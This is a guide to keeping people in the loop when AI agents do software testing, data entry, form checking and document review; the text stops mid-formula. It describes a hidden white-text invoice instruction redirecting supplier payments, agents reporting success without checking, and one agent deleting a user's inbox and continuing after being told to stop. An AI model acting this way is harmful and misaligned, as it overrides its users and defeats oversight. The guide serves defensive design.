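# Human review of AI agents in software testing, form checking, data entry and document review

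## What these agents do and what it means to keep a person in the loop

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen. It receives a picture of the display and returns clicks and keystrokes, so it can use most programs an office clerk can, including old ones not designed for automation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which build the underlying AI models, all offer this ability to software developers. Microsoft offers it in Copilot Studio, its product for building office agents. It became generally available there in May 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, lists repetitive data entry, form filling and web application testing among the uses.

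Much of this work ends in a changed record or a message to someone outside the organisation. An organisation that gives this work to an agent may therefore want to keep a human in the loop, meaning that the agent's result takes effect only if a person makes a decision before, during or after its work. The phrase covers very different arrangements, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the agent does at each step.

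### The working cycle

OpenAI describes a three-step exchange in which the developer's application sends the model a task, carries out the actions the model returns, and sends back a screenshot. In OpenAI's example, the task is to open a filter panel on a web page if it is closed, then type "penguin" in the search box. The model may first request only a screenshot. It can then return a short structured message containing a left click at screen position 405, 157, where the search box is, and the text to type. OpenAI notes that the label "completed" on such a message means only that the model has finished writing it, and that the application must still perform the click. The application then does so and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a closing message instead of another action, or the run reaches a limit the developer has set.

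The model proposes actions and other software executes them. The earlier edition of OpenAI's *Computer use* likened that software to the hands on the keyboard and mouse. A developer can put a person between proposal and execution, and Google has built in support for this. Each action from its current models comes with a one-sentence "intent", such as a note that the click is meant to select the search box. An internal safety system may also classify the action as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked.

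Models now often return several actions at once, and a batch can complete a multistep operation within one turn. A person who saw only the first click of a batch could approve opening a form and find it already submitted. In *Computer use tool*, the documentation for its Claude models, Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a human check to run it before each action. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends having the model write short programs, with loops and conditions, to operate the interface. In OpenAI's sample code, the application prints the program and waits for the user to type "yes". An accounts clerk usually can't judge what that program will do, though a programmer may be able to.

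A run leaves two accounts of what happened. The agent's closing message is its self-report, and the action log is the surrounding software's record of the clicks and keystrokes that took place. Google's "intent" notes count as self-report because they contain the model's description of what a click was for, which isn't evidence of what it hit. OpenAI advises developers to check the actual outcome rather than rely only on the final answer. In one of its demonstrations, the model creates a visitor badge for someone named Mira, and the application reports success only after finding the words "Badge ready: Mira" on the page.

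The screenshots also contain text from outsiders, such as an invoice from an unknown supplier. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in a web page or an image, even against the user's instructions. Attackers can exploit this weakness through prompt injection. OpenAI's rule is that nothing on the screen can grant permission, however official it looks.

### Scripts, program interfaces and screens

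A fixed script performs steps that a programmer wrote in advance, such as opening a page, pressing a button with a certain name, or pasting a value. If the button is gone, the script will usually stop with an error. Microsoft presents this as the problem with traditional automation, because supplier websites change without warning and even simple scripts then need constant maintenance. In *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)*, Microsoft claims that its agent keeps working when buttons or screens change. This flexibility has a drawback for whoever checks the work, because an agent that can find a moved button can also choose the wrong one and continue.

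An agent can also bypass the screen and call a program interface (an API), which lets one program pass data to another. The agent sends named values, such as a supplier number and an amount, and the receiving system can reject a date where it expects a sum of money. A click at position 405, 157 doesn't show what was pressed, so a reviewer also needs the matching screenshot. An agent's work is therefore usually easier to check when an API is available. The case for working through the screen is strongest with older systems that have no API. The two approaches can also be combined. OpenAI notes that a developer can give the model a tool that selects an element of a web page without coordinates, or one that returns the page's text.

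### Reading, drafting and committing

An agent's actions differ in their effects, however it reaches the software. Reading collects information. Drafting produces something that has no effect until somebody uses it. A commit step changes a record, sends something out or binds someone. The table divides one task from each of four common office jobs into these three kinds of action.

| Job | Example task | Reading | Drafting | Commit step |
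|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software testing | Check that customers can reset a password in the new version of a web shop | Go through the reset on a test copy and note what each screen shows | Write up any failure as a bug report | File the report, or mark the version as passed |
| Data entry | Enter a supplier's invoice in the accounts system | Find the supplier, amount and due date in the PDF | Fill in the entry form | Press Submit |
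| Form checking | Check a travel expense claim against its receipts | Compare each line with its receipt | List what is missing or does not match | Return the claim to the employee, or accept it |
| Document review | Look for renewal and liability clauses in a supplier's contract | Read the contract | Mark the clauses and comment on them | Send the comments to the supplier, or clear the contract for signature |

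A single run can easily include all of these tasks. One of Microsoft's sample instructions tells the agent to open an invoice, copy its data into a form and submit the form, with "no confirmation needed". OpenAI's earlier guide recommended the opposite default, with the agent doing as much safe work as it can and pausing just before the action that creates a risk outside the system.

The line between drafting and committing depends on where the work happens. The typing and clicking in the password test would be commit steps in the live shop, but the test runs on a copy where no customer's account is at risk. An agent can also commit before it clicks Submit. OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it, and some web forms save each field as the user fills it in, so a bank account number may reach the other party while the form still looks like a draft.

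The idea of automating some stages of a task and not others is much older than these agents. Engineers had long ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels, where more automation always meant less human control. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A designer can set the level of automation for each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

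Reading an invoice corresponds roughly to acquiring and analysing information, and pressing Submit to implementation. Drafting fits less neatly, because an agent that fills in the entry form has already made choices, such as which department's budget bears the cost. If a clerk then presses Submit herself, the last function stays fully manual, but she may still be passing on a choice she never considered. Parasuraman and colleagues made the effect on human performance the primary test of a design, and the system's reliability and the harm its actions could cause secondary tests. They argued that automation changes human work and does not merely replace it. The clerk, for example, used to type in invoices and now checks the agent's entries against them.

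### Five forms of involvement, on one invoice

Suppose that a furniture supplier bills a company for €1,840, that an agent enters the invoice in the accounts system, and that the company pays everything in the system each Friday. (The figures here and below are illustrative.)

The clerk could approve the action before it happens. After the agent fills in the form, but before it presses Submit, she sees an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse one proposed action. OpenAI's booking demonstration works this way with a fictional reservation. Her approval applies to the screen as it was when she gave it, but the screen may change before the agent clicks. In another OpenAI sample, the application checks a button's position again after approval and blocks the click if the button has moved.

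A checkpoint, which comes earlier and covers more, is a planned point where the agent stops until a person has checked the work so far. Here the agent might stop after reading the PDF so the clerk can check the supplier, amount and bank account against the original before the agent enters any of them in the form.

The agent might instead submit the invoice on Tuesday, with the clerk reviewing the finished entry on Thursday. She is in the loop only if Friday's payment waits for her review. If the money goes out whether or not she has looked, she is only reviewing what the agent has already done.

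The finance manager might instead check a random sample at the end of the month, fully auditing 20 of the 400 invoices, including invoices that passed without review. The furniture invoice has a one in twenty chance of being among them. The sample can help the manager estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, but it does little to protect any particular payment. On the strict definition, it does not put a person in the loop, because the other 380 invoices take effect without anyone's decision.

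Taking over means the person does the step herself. If the accounts system requires a new password halfway through the entry, the clerk takes control, sets the password and hands control back. OpenAI's earlier guide required such a hand-off for the final step of a password change and for getting past a browser's security warning. A question from the agent is a smaller interruption, because the person only supplies a fact and the agent stays in control. If the invoice lacks an order number, the agent in Microsoft's product can pause, ask a designated reviewer for it and resume from the same step.

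A person can also approve some actions before the run begins. Under OpenAI's earlier guide, the user's instructions could give advance permission for actions such as uploading or renaming files, but the agent was supposed to ask for confirmation immediately before deleting data, completing a financial transaction or submitting something to a third party on the user's behalf.

### When the click is not a decision

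All of these arrangements rely on somebody noticing when the agent is wrong. This is hard with silent errors, which produce no error message and look like finished work. For example, an agent might enter €1,480 instead of €1,840, and the form would accept the number and show a confirmation page. The agent's own report may not reveal the mistake, since Anthropic says Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking the results. Anthropic advises against using Claude without human oversight for tasks that require perfect precision.

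Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence contradicts it. For example, an agent filling in a form may select dollars as the currency when the PDF open beside the form shows euros. A clerk who can see both may still approve the entry because the agent has been right all week.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many approval prompts. A clerk might read the morning's first prompts line by line, but by the seventieth press Allow as soon as the box appears. This can happen even if she doesn't trust the agent. Automation bias can mislead a reviewer on the first item, whereas fatigue builds up with the number of prompts, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Adding prompts to catch an error such as a wrong currency could well make the fatigue worse.

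Microsoft warned in its preview documentation that a reviewer who had not started the run would probably not see the agent's activity, and so could not properly verify the request. Such a reviewer can still approve it. The system will record the approval and the agent will go ahead, just as if a clerk had compared every field with the PDF, so a recorded approval does not show that anyone checked the request.

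## Choosing the first tasks to hand over

An organisation should start with work where a missed mistake does little damage and where staff can find out how often the agent makes mistakes. It shouldn't start with work that is safe only while the reviewer pays attention, because a reviewer can approve work without looking at it and the record may not show that.

### Five tests of a first task

A good first task produces a result that someone can undo. Anyone can delete a draft bug report, but nobody can take back an email to a supplier, and a wrong payment can be recovered only if the recipient cooperates. Correcting a wrong invoice amount helps only if someone does it before the invoice is paid.

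The first tasks should also take less time to check than to do. Comparing an amount on the screen with the amount on an invoice takes seconds, while typing in the whole invoice takes minutes. Checking time can vary widely within a single job. If an agent reports that a contract's liability clause is on page 14, the reviewer only has to check that page. If it reports that the contract has no liability clause, she has to read the whole contract to confirm this, which is the work she wanted to hand over.

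The first tasks handed over should have a right answer to check against. A reviewer can check an invoice total of €1,840 against the invoice, for example. But whether a supplier's cap on liability is acceptable depends on how much risk the company will bear, and two competent lawyers may disagree. If a reviewer disagrees with the agent on such a point, it's unclear whether to count the disagreement as an error.

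In the first tasks handed over, a mistake should harm nobody before someone finds it. Even a reversible mistake can do harm in that time. A manager can reopen a wrongly rejected expense claim, but the employee may have waited a month for her money.

Finally, the task should come up often enough for reviewers to measure the agent's error rate. As a statistical rule of thumb, if they fully check n items and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). After checking 300 invoices and finding no errors, they can conclude only that the agent probably gets fewer than 1 in 100 wrong. A company with 400 invoices a month can collect that evidence in about three weeks, but a legal team with 20 contracts a month would need 15 months, and the software might well change in that time.

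If several tasks pass, it makes sense to start with the one that has the plainest screen. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, built pairs of test applications with similar functions and changed one version in each pair, for example by keeping the current state visible, leaving controls in fixed places or adding buttons for going forward and back. Combining the changes raised agents' success rates by as much as 46 percentage points. The experiments used fairly small models and allowed at most 30 steps, so the strongest agents may gain less. Even so, an accounts program with labelled buttons looks like a better starting point than one with unlabelled icons and menus that appear only under the mouse pointer.

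### Why routine work can still be risky

A routine task is one that occurs often and varies little from case to case, but its risk depends on how much harm one error does and how soon someone notices. Changing a supplier's bank details is routine, with the same form and the same few fields every time. Yet one wrong account number can send every later payment to a stranger, which is why fraudsters forge these requests.

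The size of an action is also a poor guide to its risk. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of the research, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a click, about the simplest action available, can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. They add that a mistake that would only have produced bad text in a chat can, in live software, delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer.

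Success at the task can also hide the harm. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduced a test of agents on long computer workflows, describes an agent that uploaded a project to GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code. The upload included an access key that somebody had left in one of the project's files. Uploading a project is routine for programmers, and a reviewer who checked only whether the upload had worked would have approved this one.

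An agent can also repeat the same mistake across many documents. A tired clerk might mistype one date, but an agent that reads 04/05 as 5 April instead of 4 May on a British supplier's invoice may do so on every invoice from that supplier. A reviewer can easily find such errors by checking a sample, but they are expensive if missed.

### The cost rule

The tests won't settle every case, and some tasks pass four of them and half-pass the fifth. A comparison of average costs per item can help. Hand the task over when

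r + p·d·f + p(1 − d)L < h + qL

The left side is the average time and loss per item when the agent does the work. A person reviews every item, which takes time r. The agent gets a share p of the items wrong. Reviewers find a share d of those errors (the catch rate), and each one takes time f to fix. They miss the remaining share, 1 − d, and each missed error causes a loss L. The right side is the average time and loss per item when a person does the work, which is the time h plus the person's error rate q times L. All times and losses have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of staff time.

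Suppose a clerk takes 3 minutes to enter an invoice and gets 1% of them wrong. The agent gets 4% wrong, a one-minute review catches 70% of its errors, and each caught error takes 2 minutes to fix. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) If a missed error takes 30 minutes of phone calls and corrections to resolve, using the agent takes 1 + 0.056 + 0.36, or about 1.4 minutes of staff time per invoice. Using the clerk takes 3 + 0.3, or 3.3 minutes, so the company should hand the task over.

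Now suppose the agent is entering a supplier's bank details and a missed error costs €5,000, equivalent to 10,000 minutes of labour at €30 an hour. Including the expected loss from missed errors, each item takes the equivalent of about 121 minutes with the agent and 103 with the clerk. The clerk should therefore keep the task, even though the work on the screen and the time the agent saves are unchanged.

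The agent and its reviewer together miss errors in 1.2% of items (4% × 30%), compared with 1% for the clerk. Over 400 items, that is 4.8 wrong entries instead of 4. If each missed error causes half an hour of work, the extra 0.8 of an error adds 24 minutes, which is small compared with the time saved. The two options take the same total time if each missed error causes 972 minutes of work, or about 16 hours.

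That threshold depends heavily on the catch rate. If reviewers caught 75% of errors, the agent and reviewer would let through the same number as the clerk, and using the agent would save time however large the loss. If they caught 50%, the threshold would fall to 196 minutes. An organisation that hasn't measured its catch rate using known mistakes therefore has no good reason to trust a result that favours the agent on a high-loss task.

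By the same arithmetic, reviewing every item can take more time than it saves. If a missed error adds 30 minutes of work, leaving the agent's work unreviewed would add an average of 0.04 × 30, or 1.2 minutes per invoice, slightly less than the 1.4 minutes with review. In this example, reviewing every item saves time only when a missed error adds more than about 38 minutes. But a company needs to know the agent's error rate to make this calculation, so it needs to check everything at the start, even on tasks where a missed error adds little work.

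The rule ignores the price of running the agent, which may be trivial for one invoice but isn't for long tasks. The best configuration in XLANG Lab's tests cost about $72 per task. The rule also uses averages, so L can look tolerable even when a task occasionally causes a ruinous loss. And a company that counts only its own losses will leave out the harm to the employee who waited a month for her expenses. For these reasons, the rule is better suited to ruling a task out than to overriding a failed test.

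### How reliable the agents are

To apply the rule, an organisation needs the agent's error rate on its own task. Published tests give only a rough idea of it. Agents do well on short tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a company's copy of the official results from August, lists 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 90.2% for the leading system. The tasks in the original OSWorld, on which this test is based, take a person about two minutes. At an 86% success rate, an agent still fails roughly one task in seven. In the invoice example, a 14% error rate lowers the threshold at which the clerk becomes cheaper from 972 minutes to about 56.

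Long workflows are much harder. OSWorld 2.0 contains 108 of them, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. They average about 27 scoring checkpoints each, which are conditions the finished work must meet, not pauses for human review. Full completion is the share of tasks that meet every condition. Partial credit is the average share of the score achieved, including on tasks the agent didn't finish correctly.

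In June 2026, the best agent XLANG Lab tested, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% partial credit. Agents did much worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models in that comparison completed a task that takes more than 163 minutes.

In one task that resembles ordinary office work, the agent has to submit an expense claim in an old reimbursement system, following a PDF guide. It must match receipts against emails and bank records, take account of a new email that arrives during the work, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting. XLANG Lab found that agents usually coped with the clicking and typing across the whole test. Their errors, which were mostly silent, were losing track of instructions, missing information that arrived midway, guessing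 when they should have asked, and skipping the final check.

Scores have risen quickly since June, though the newer figures are hard to compare. In September Anthropic reported 41.7% full completion and 77.9% partial credit for Claude Fable 5.1. It used a newer release of the tasks, with further corrections to their setup and grading, and warned that the results were not directly comparable with earlier ones. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark, lists two results for Claude Opus 5 on its *OSWorld 2.0* results page, 44.33% and 31.43% full completion, both at maximum effort with the same type of tool. Steel.dev cautions on its own results page, *OSWorld 2*, that the June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading, which may explain part of that gap.

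Many of the headline figures include partial credit for tasks the agent did not finish. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task. Steel.dev lists this as a partial score on the "offline subset", which contains 82 of the 108 tasks according to *RSIAgent* (2026), a research paper that used the same subset. A buyer who read 72.6% as the share of tasks the agent finishes would be badly misled. *OSWorld 2.0*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts full completion instead. That is the better measure for deciding what to hand over, because an invoice entry with the right supplier, date and department is still wrong if the amount is wrong.

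Partial credit shows that a typical failed task is more than half right. If 41.7% of tasks earned full credit and the average over all tasks was 77.9%, then the tasks the agent failed earned about 62% on average. The gap between partial and full credit is wider in legal work. Anthropic reported that, on more than 1,200 tasks written by the legal software company Harvey, Claude Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the individual criteria but met all of them on only 19.1% of tasks. The reviewer of such a document would be looking for a few faults in mostly sound work.

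None of these results gives an error rate for a particular office. More than 40% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 come from research, education and creative production, and most of the benchmark is much harder than copying an invoice. But the short tests may overstate how well agents perform, since real invoices arrive crooked, incomplete or in the wrong currency. A company should treat the published figures as a warning about long tasks and count errors on its own documents.

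### How errors compound

Longer tasks are more likely to fail, partly because each step adds another chance of error. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and every step has to be right, it will complete about 82% of 20-step tasks (0.99^20) and about 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 95% of its 20-step tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that no failure gets repaired, and neither assumption is quite true. An agent may notice that it opened the wrong menu and go back. Failures also cluster, because one forgotten instruction can spoil several parts of the result. The September figures show strong clustering. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of tasks, but only about one task in a thousand would pass if each of 27 scoring conditions had an independent 77.9% chance of passing.

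So the formula's 82% is not a reliable estimate of the success rate for a real 20-step task, but longer tasks are still more likely to fail. Agents don't do much to counteract this. XLANG Lab found that the models it studied spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Short tasks are therefore better ones to start with. "Read these six fields from the invoice" is a better first task than "process this invoice", even if the company eventually wants the agent to do all of it.

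### An order for the four jobs

For software testing, data entry, form checking and document review, the tests and the cost rule suggest handing over the parts of each job in roughly this order.

| Order | Software testing | Data entry | Form checking | Document review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start here | Run set tests on a copy of the system | Compare existing entries with their invoices and list mismatches | Compare claim lines with receipts and list empty fields | Find named clauses and give their page numbers |
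| Next | Draft bug reports | Fill in the entry form without submitting it | Draft the note asking for a missing receipt | Draft comments on the clauses |
| Later | File the reports in the internal tracker | Submit entries that wait for a later payment run | Return incomplete claims to employees | Add comments to the internal file |
| Last, if at all | Mark the version as passed | Change a supplier's bank details | Accept claims for payment | Send comments to the supplier or clear the contract for signature |

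The read-only checks in the first row change no record, and the tests change only the copy. If the agent wrongly reports a mismatch, somebody spends a minute confirming that the two numbers match. If it misses a mismatch, the company is no worse off than before, as long as nobody has stopped doing an existing check because the agent now does it. People can easily forget this condition after the agent has worked well for a few weeks.

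The drafts in the second row can still influence the person who uses them. The commit steps in the third row stay inside the organisation, and staff can usually correct mistakes in them before they have much effect. In the last row, an error can reach customers, move money or bind the company. Under the rule, a company may eventually be justified in using an agent even there, if the agent's error rate falls far enough, but it can't know that from its first month of invoices.

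Two conditions apply to the first row. First, the copy used for software testing must be separate from live systems. Test systems are sometimes still connected to the live mail server, in which case an agent that tries the password reset on 500 test accounts may email 500 customers. Second, the agent should work from an account that can't change records or submit forms, so that it can't submit anything even if text hidden in a supplier's PDF misleads it into ignoring an instruction not to press Submit.

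Jobs in the same row differ too. A reviewer can check a definite number on an invoice, but can find a missed clause only by reading the whole contract. Data entry and form checking are therefore often better first projects than document review, even though all three begin with reading.

### Where the EU AI Act draws its line

The EU's AI Act also separates the minor parts of a process from the parts that influence a decision. Its Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education and access to public benefits. The Act classes AI systems intended for those uses as high-risk, and they have to meet additional requirements, including human oversight. Much of the work in the table above, such as testing a web shop or entering a supplier's invoices, isn't on the list. But when the forms being checked are job applications or benefit claims, it matters whether the AI does a minor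 part of the process or influences the decision.

Article 6(3) allows the provider of a system with a listed use to exempt it if the system is intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns or deviations in earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment, or perform a preparatory task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these conditions. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that consultation on the draft would run until 23 June, and *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, still described the guidelines as a draft in late July. Secure Privacy says the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, so the wording may change before then.

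The Commission's examples of narrow procedural tasks include turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting documents into fixed categories and detecting duplicates. Flagging incomplete forms so that they go back to the applicant may also qualify. Scoring documents or labelling them "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task. Preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and linking files before the assessment begins. Giving an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines may count as preparatory, but recommending how to decide the case does not.

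If a system with a listed use profiles people, it always counts as high-risk and can't use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability, health or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling. A system that looks for deviations in a company's past hiring decisions might otherwise qualify for the exemption, but the Commission treats it as profiling if it evaluates the recruiters who made those decisions.

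The Act and the table give largely the same results for sorting, copying and comparing. They differ elsewhere because the Act classifies a system by its purpose and its influence on a decision, while the table orders tasks by the consequences of an error. An agent that ranks job applicants changes no record, so its actions alone would put it in the first row, but the ranking takes it outside the narrow procedural exemption. Sending an incomplete benefit form back to the applicant is a commit step, which the table puts later, yet the Commission may accept it as procedural. Changing a supplier's bank details, the most expensive mistake in the worked example, isn't a listed use under the Act. An organisation therefore has to check each task against both the Act and the table.

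Adding a reviewer doesn't get a system out of the high-risk class either. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law-firm article from Data Protection Report, states that there is "NO human-in-the-loop exemption". The Commission reasons that a person's involvement can't change what the system is for, though it may help show that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory. A provider that relies on the exemption for such tasks must document its assessment before the system goes into use and register the system in an EU database. Splitting the work between agents won't help. If one agent sorts benefit claims, another extracts the figures and a third recommends an outcome, the Commission would classify them together, by what they jointly contribute to the decision.

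## Where the agent must stop, and how often

Before an agent's first run, the organisation has to decide which actions the agent must stop for, such as submitting a form, and what will make it stop. A long run can go wrong well before the agent reaches that point, so the organisation also has to decide how many earlier checkpoints to include.

### Which actions need a stop

The agent needs to stop for review before an action if it could do harm before anyone is likely to correct it. It needs to stop before changing the supplier's bank details, but not before saving a draft of the furniture invoice. It may not need to stop before submitting the entry either, if the clerk always reviews entries before Friday's payment.

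OpenAI's earlier guide and Google's sample instructions for developers both have the agent ask before the most serious actions, such as sending a message or making a payment. They differ on smaller, related steps. Google's sample has the agent ask before it logs in to any account, downloads a file or transfers the user's data between systems. OpenAI's guide lets the agent upload files and log in to a site the user asked it to visit, if the user's first instruction allowed it.

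Suppose an agent collects 400 invoices a month from suppliers' websites. Under Google's sample rules, it might ask before downloading each file, before copying the data into the accounts system and before submitting the entry. That would make 1,200 prompts a month, 800 of them for steps a clerk could easily undo. OpenAI's guide allows the agent to group several risky actions into one prompt if they are imminent and well defined, but not to include later steps that are still unclear. The clerk could then approve the supplier, the amount and the submission together.

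### Asking the agent to stop, and making it stop

The easiest way to add a stop is to write it into the agent's instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. The model reads instructions as text, along with everything else on its screen. It will usually follow them, but nothing forces it to, and losing track of instructions was a common error in XLANG Lab's long tasks.

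A developer can instead make the software that carries out the clicks hold back an action until a person answers, whatever the model has written. But the software has to recognise the action first, and a click's coordinates don't show that the button underneath is Submit. Google lets developers remove "click" from the actions available to the agent and add a tool that hands control to the user. The agent can still press Enter, though, which submits many web forms.

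Using another AI model to recognise risky actions helps only partly. Yan built a program in which a model labelled software tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, and then simulated a rule banning the agent from using a given type of tool. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. When it sent uncertain cases to the user, 11% could still run without review, because the model had labelled some tools wrongly with high confidence.

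Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that a guard is effective only against actions that pass through it. An agent that is only configured to consult the guard can act without consulting it. In Turan's account, the strongest arrangement removes the agent's direct ability to act, so that it can act only through the guard.

For office work, the simplest version of this is an account that can save drafts but not submit them. If the agent tries to submit, by clicking or by pressing Enter, the accounts system blocks the attempt. The agent needs its own account, since under the clerk's login it would have all the clerk's permissions. Someone should also log in as the agent and try to submit an entry, because permission names in old systems can be misleading.

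Some old systems can't separate the two rights. With these systems, the agent can write its entries to a spreadsheet, which the clerk checks and loads into the system, or it can submit entries itself, as long as a different person has to release the payments.

A technical limit controls who can submit work but doesn't improve the work. If the clerk submits a wrong draft without checking it, the supplier receives the wrong amount even though the limit worked as intended.

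### Confirmation settings in three products

Google's models come with seven categories of safety policy:

- financial transactions
- changes to sensitive records
- communication
- account creation
- changes to files and other data
- consent to cookies and privacy terms
- acceptance of legal agreements

Google's safety system can block an action in one of these categories or require confirmation for it. Developers can switch off individual categories, as one of Google's examples does for an agent that archives old log files.

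The developer's application still has to carry out the stop. In Google's sample code, the function that should ask the user prints the reason for the stop and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The function is a placeholder, but an application that used it unchanged would continue past every stop without the user's approval.

OpenAI's earlier guide sorts actions by whether the user must take over, must confirm immediately beforehand or can give permission in advance. Actions that need confirmation immediately beforehand include changing sharing settings, installing downloaded software and unsubscribing from notifications. OpenAI supplies these rules largely as text for developers to paste into the agent's instructions, so by themselves they work only if the agent follows them. The guide also recommends blocking all websites and actions except those on a permitted list.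 Developers can build that list into the software, so that it applies even if the agent ignores its instructions.

In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the agent's maker names one or more reviewers. When the agent needs confirmation or missing information, it sends a request by Outlook email, and the reviewer types Yes, No or the information. If nobody answers, the run stays paused until the deadline given in the email, then stops. This is a sensible default because a missed request is never treated as approval, but it may leave a half-completed form that someone has to find.

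Microsoft warns in its preview documentation that these requests depend on the model's probabilistic behaviour, so the agent may not send one when a person would want a pause, or may send one needlessly. Microsoft tells customers not to rely on the requests as "a safety fail-safe". It also warns that the agent may ask for information it shouldn't have, and tells reviewers not to send passwords or card numbers. Microsoft may have changed the feature since the preview, but any product in which the model determines when to send a request will have the same weakness.

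### Instructions hidden in outsiders' documents

The case for a technical limit is strongest when the agent reads documents from outside the organisation. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to update the supplier's record with a new account number because the supplier has changed banks. The clerk sees an ordinary invoice, but the agent may follow the instruction. If the agent has permission to change supplier records, it could enter the new number without anyone else being involved.

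The vendors offer some protection. Google's software can scan each screenshot for hidden instructions and block the action if it finds any, but developers have to turn this on. OpenAI's earlier guide tells the agent to stop and report anything suspicious. Microsoft advises running these agents in trusted, isolated environments and checking instructions before carrying them out. The scan and OpenAI's rule both work only if a system recognises the attack, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until one version gets through.

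An agent that reads outsiders' documents should therefore not also be able to commit entries. If its account can only save drafts, a successful attack produces a bad draft that a person must still approve. One agent can read the PDF and fill in fixed fields, such as supplier number, date and amount, while a clerk or a separate program submits the entry. Those fields shouldn't include free text, because if the reading agent can pass a note to a second agent that can commit entries, it can also pass on an instruction hidden in the PDF.

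Fixed fields can still contain false values. An account number field accepts any account number, whoever it belongs to, so the submitting program should compare the entry with the number already on file and stop if they differ.

An agent with read-only access to customer records could still leak them without submitting a form if it can visit any website. OpenAI's guide counts opening a web address that contains sensitive data as sending that data to someone else. A list of permitted websites removes much of this risk. Google considers such a list safer than a list of forbidden ones, which can't include sites that nobody has thought of.

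### Permission rules that users write in advance

An organisation could try to cut the number of prompts by having users decide in advance what the agent may do. Yan tested this in a preregistered study, with the outcomes, exclusions and analysis recorded before data collection. The participants were US adults who did not work in the software industry. Of the 121 who completed the study, 113 remained after exclusions.

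Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

One group of 34 approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, an AI model had allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including every action that overreached, to the participant. A third group of 35 first set four rules of their own, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

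The people who wrote their own rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the group that approved every action and 54% in the group with the AI model. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with the AI model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

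The rules failed mainly because participants left most decisions for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For access to private information, "never" would have blocked both overreach actions without stopping any required work, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

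Writing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but it didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing the rules. Participants in all three groups reported high control, so a reviewer's sense of control is poor evidence that the arrangement works.

The study can't show that writing the rules made people more lenient, because its three designs differed in several ways at once. Nobody's money or data was at stake, and the breakdown of who approved what was exploratory. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. Even so, a rule that tells the agent to ask only postpones the decision, and how well it protects the organisation depends on the person who later answers. If a company already knows that the invoice agent should never change bank details, it should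 remove that right from the agent's account instead of having the agent ask a clerk.

### When to check a longer run

Even if the agent stops at every commit step, someone must decide how often to check its work in between. An agent that opens the wrong supplier's record at the start may complete 20 more steps before it reaches Submit. The clerk then has to find the mistake and wait while the agent repeats the work. Checking every step avoids this but may take longer than doing the job by hand.

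Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat deciding when the agent should stop as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps from the beginning to diagnose the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited for the agent to redo the rest.

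The model turns this pattern into an expected time. Suppose that the user has verified the first i steps of an N-step task and will next check after step j. With the same time costs for every step, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = c + S(i, j)·V(j) + Σ F(i, m)·[(m − i)g + k + (j − m + 1)e + V(m − 1)]

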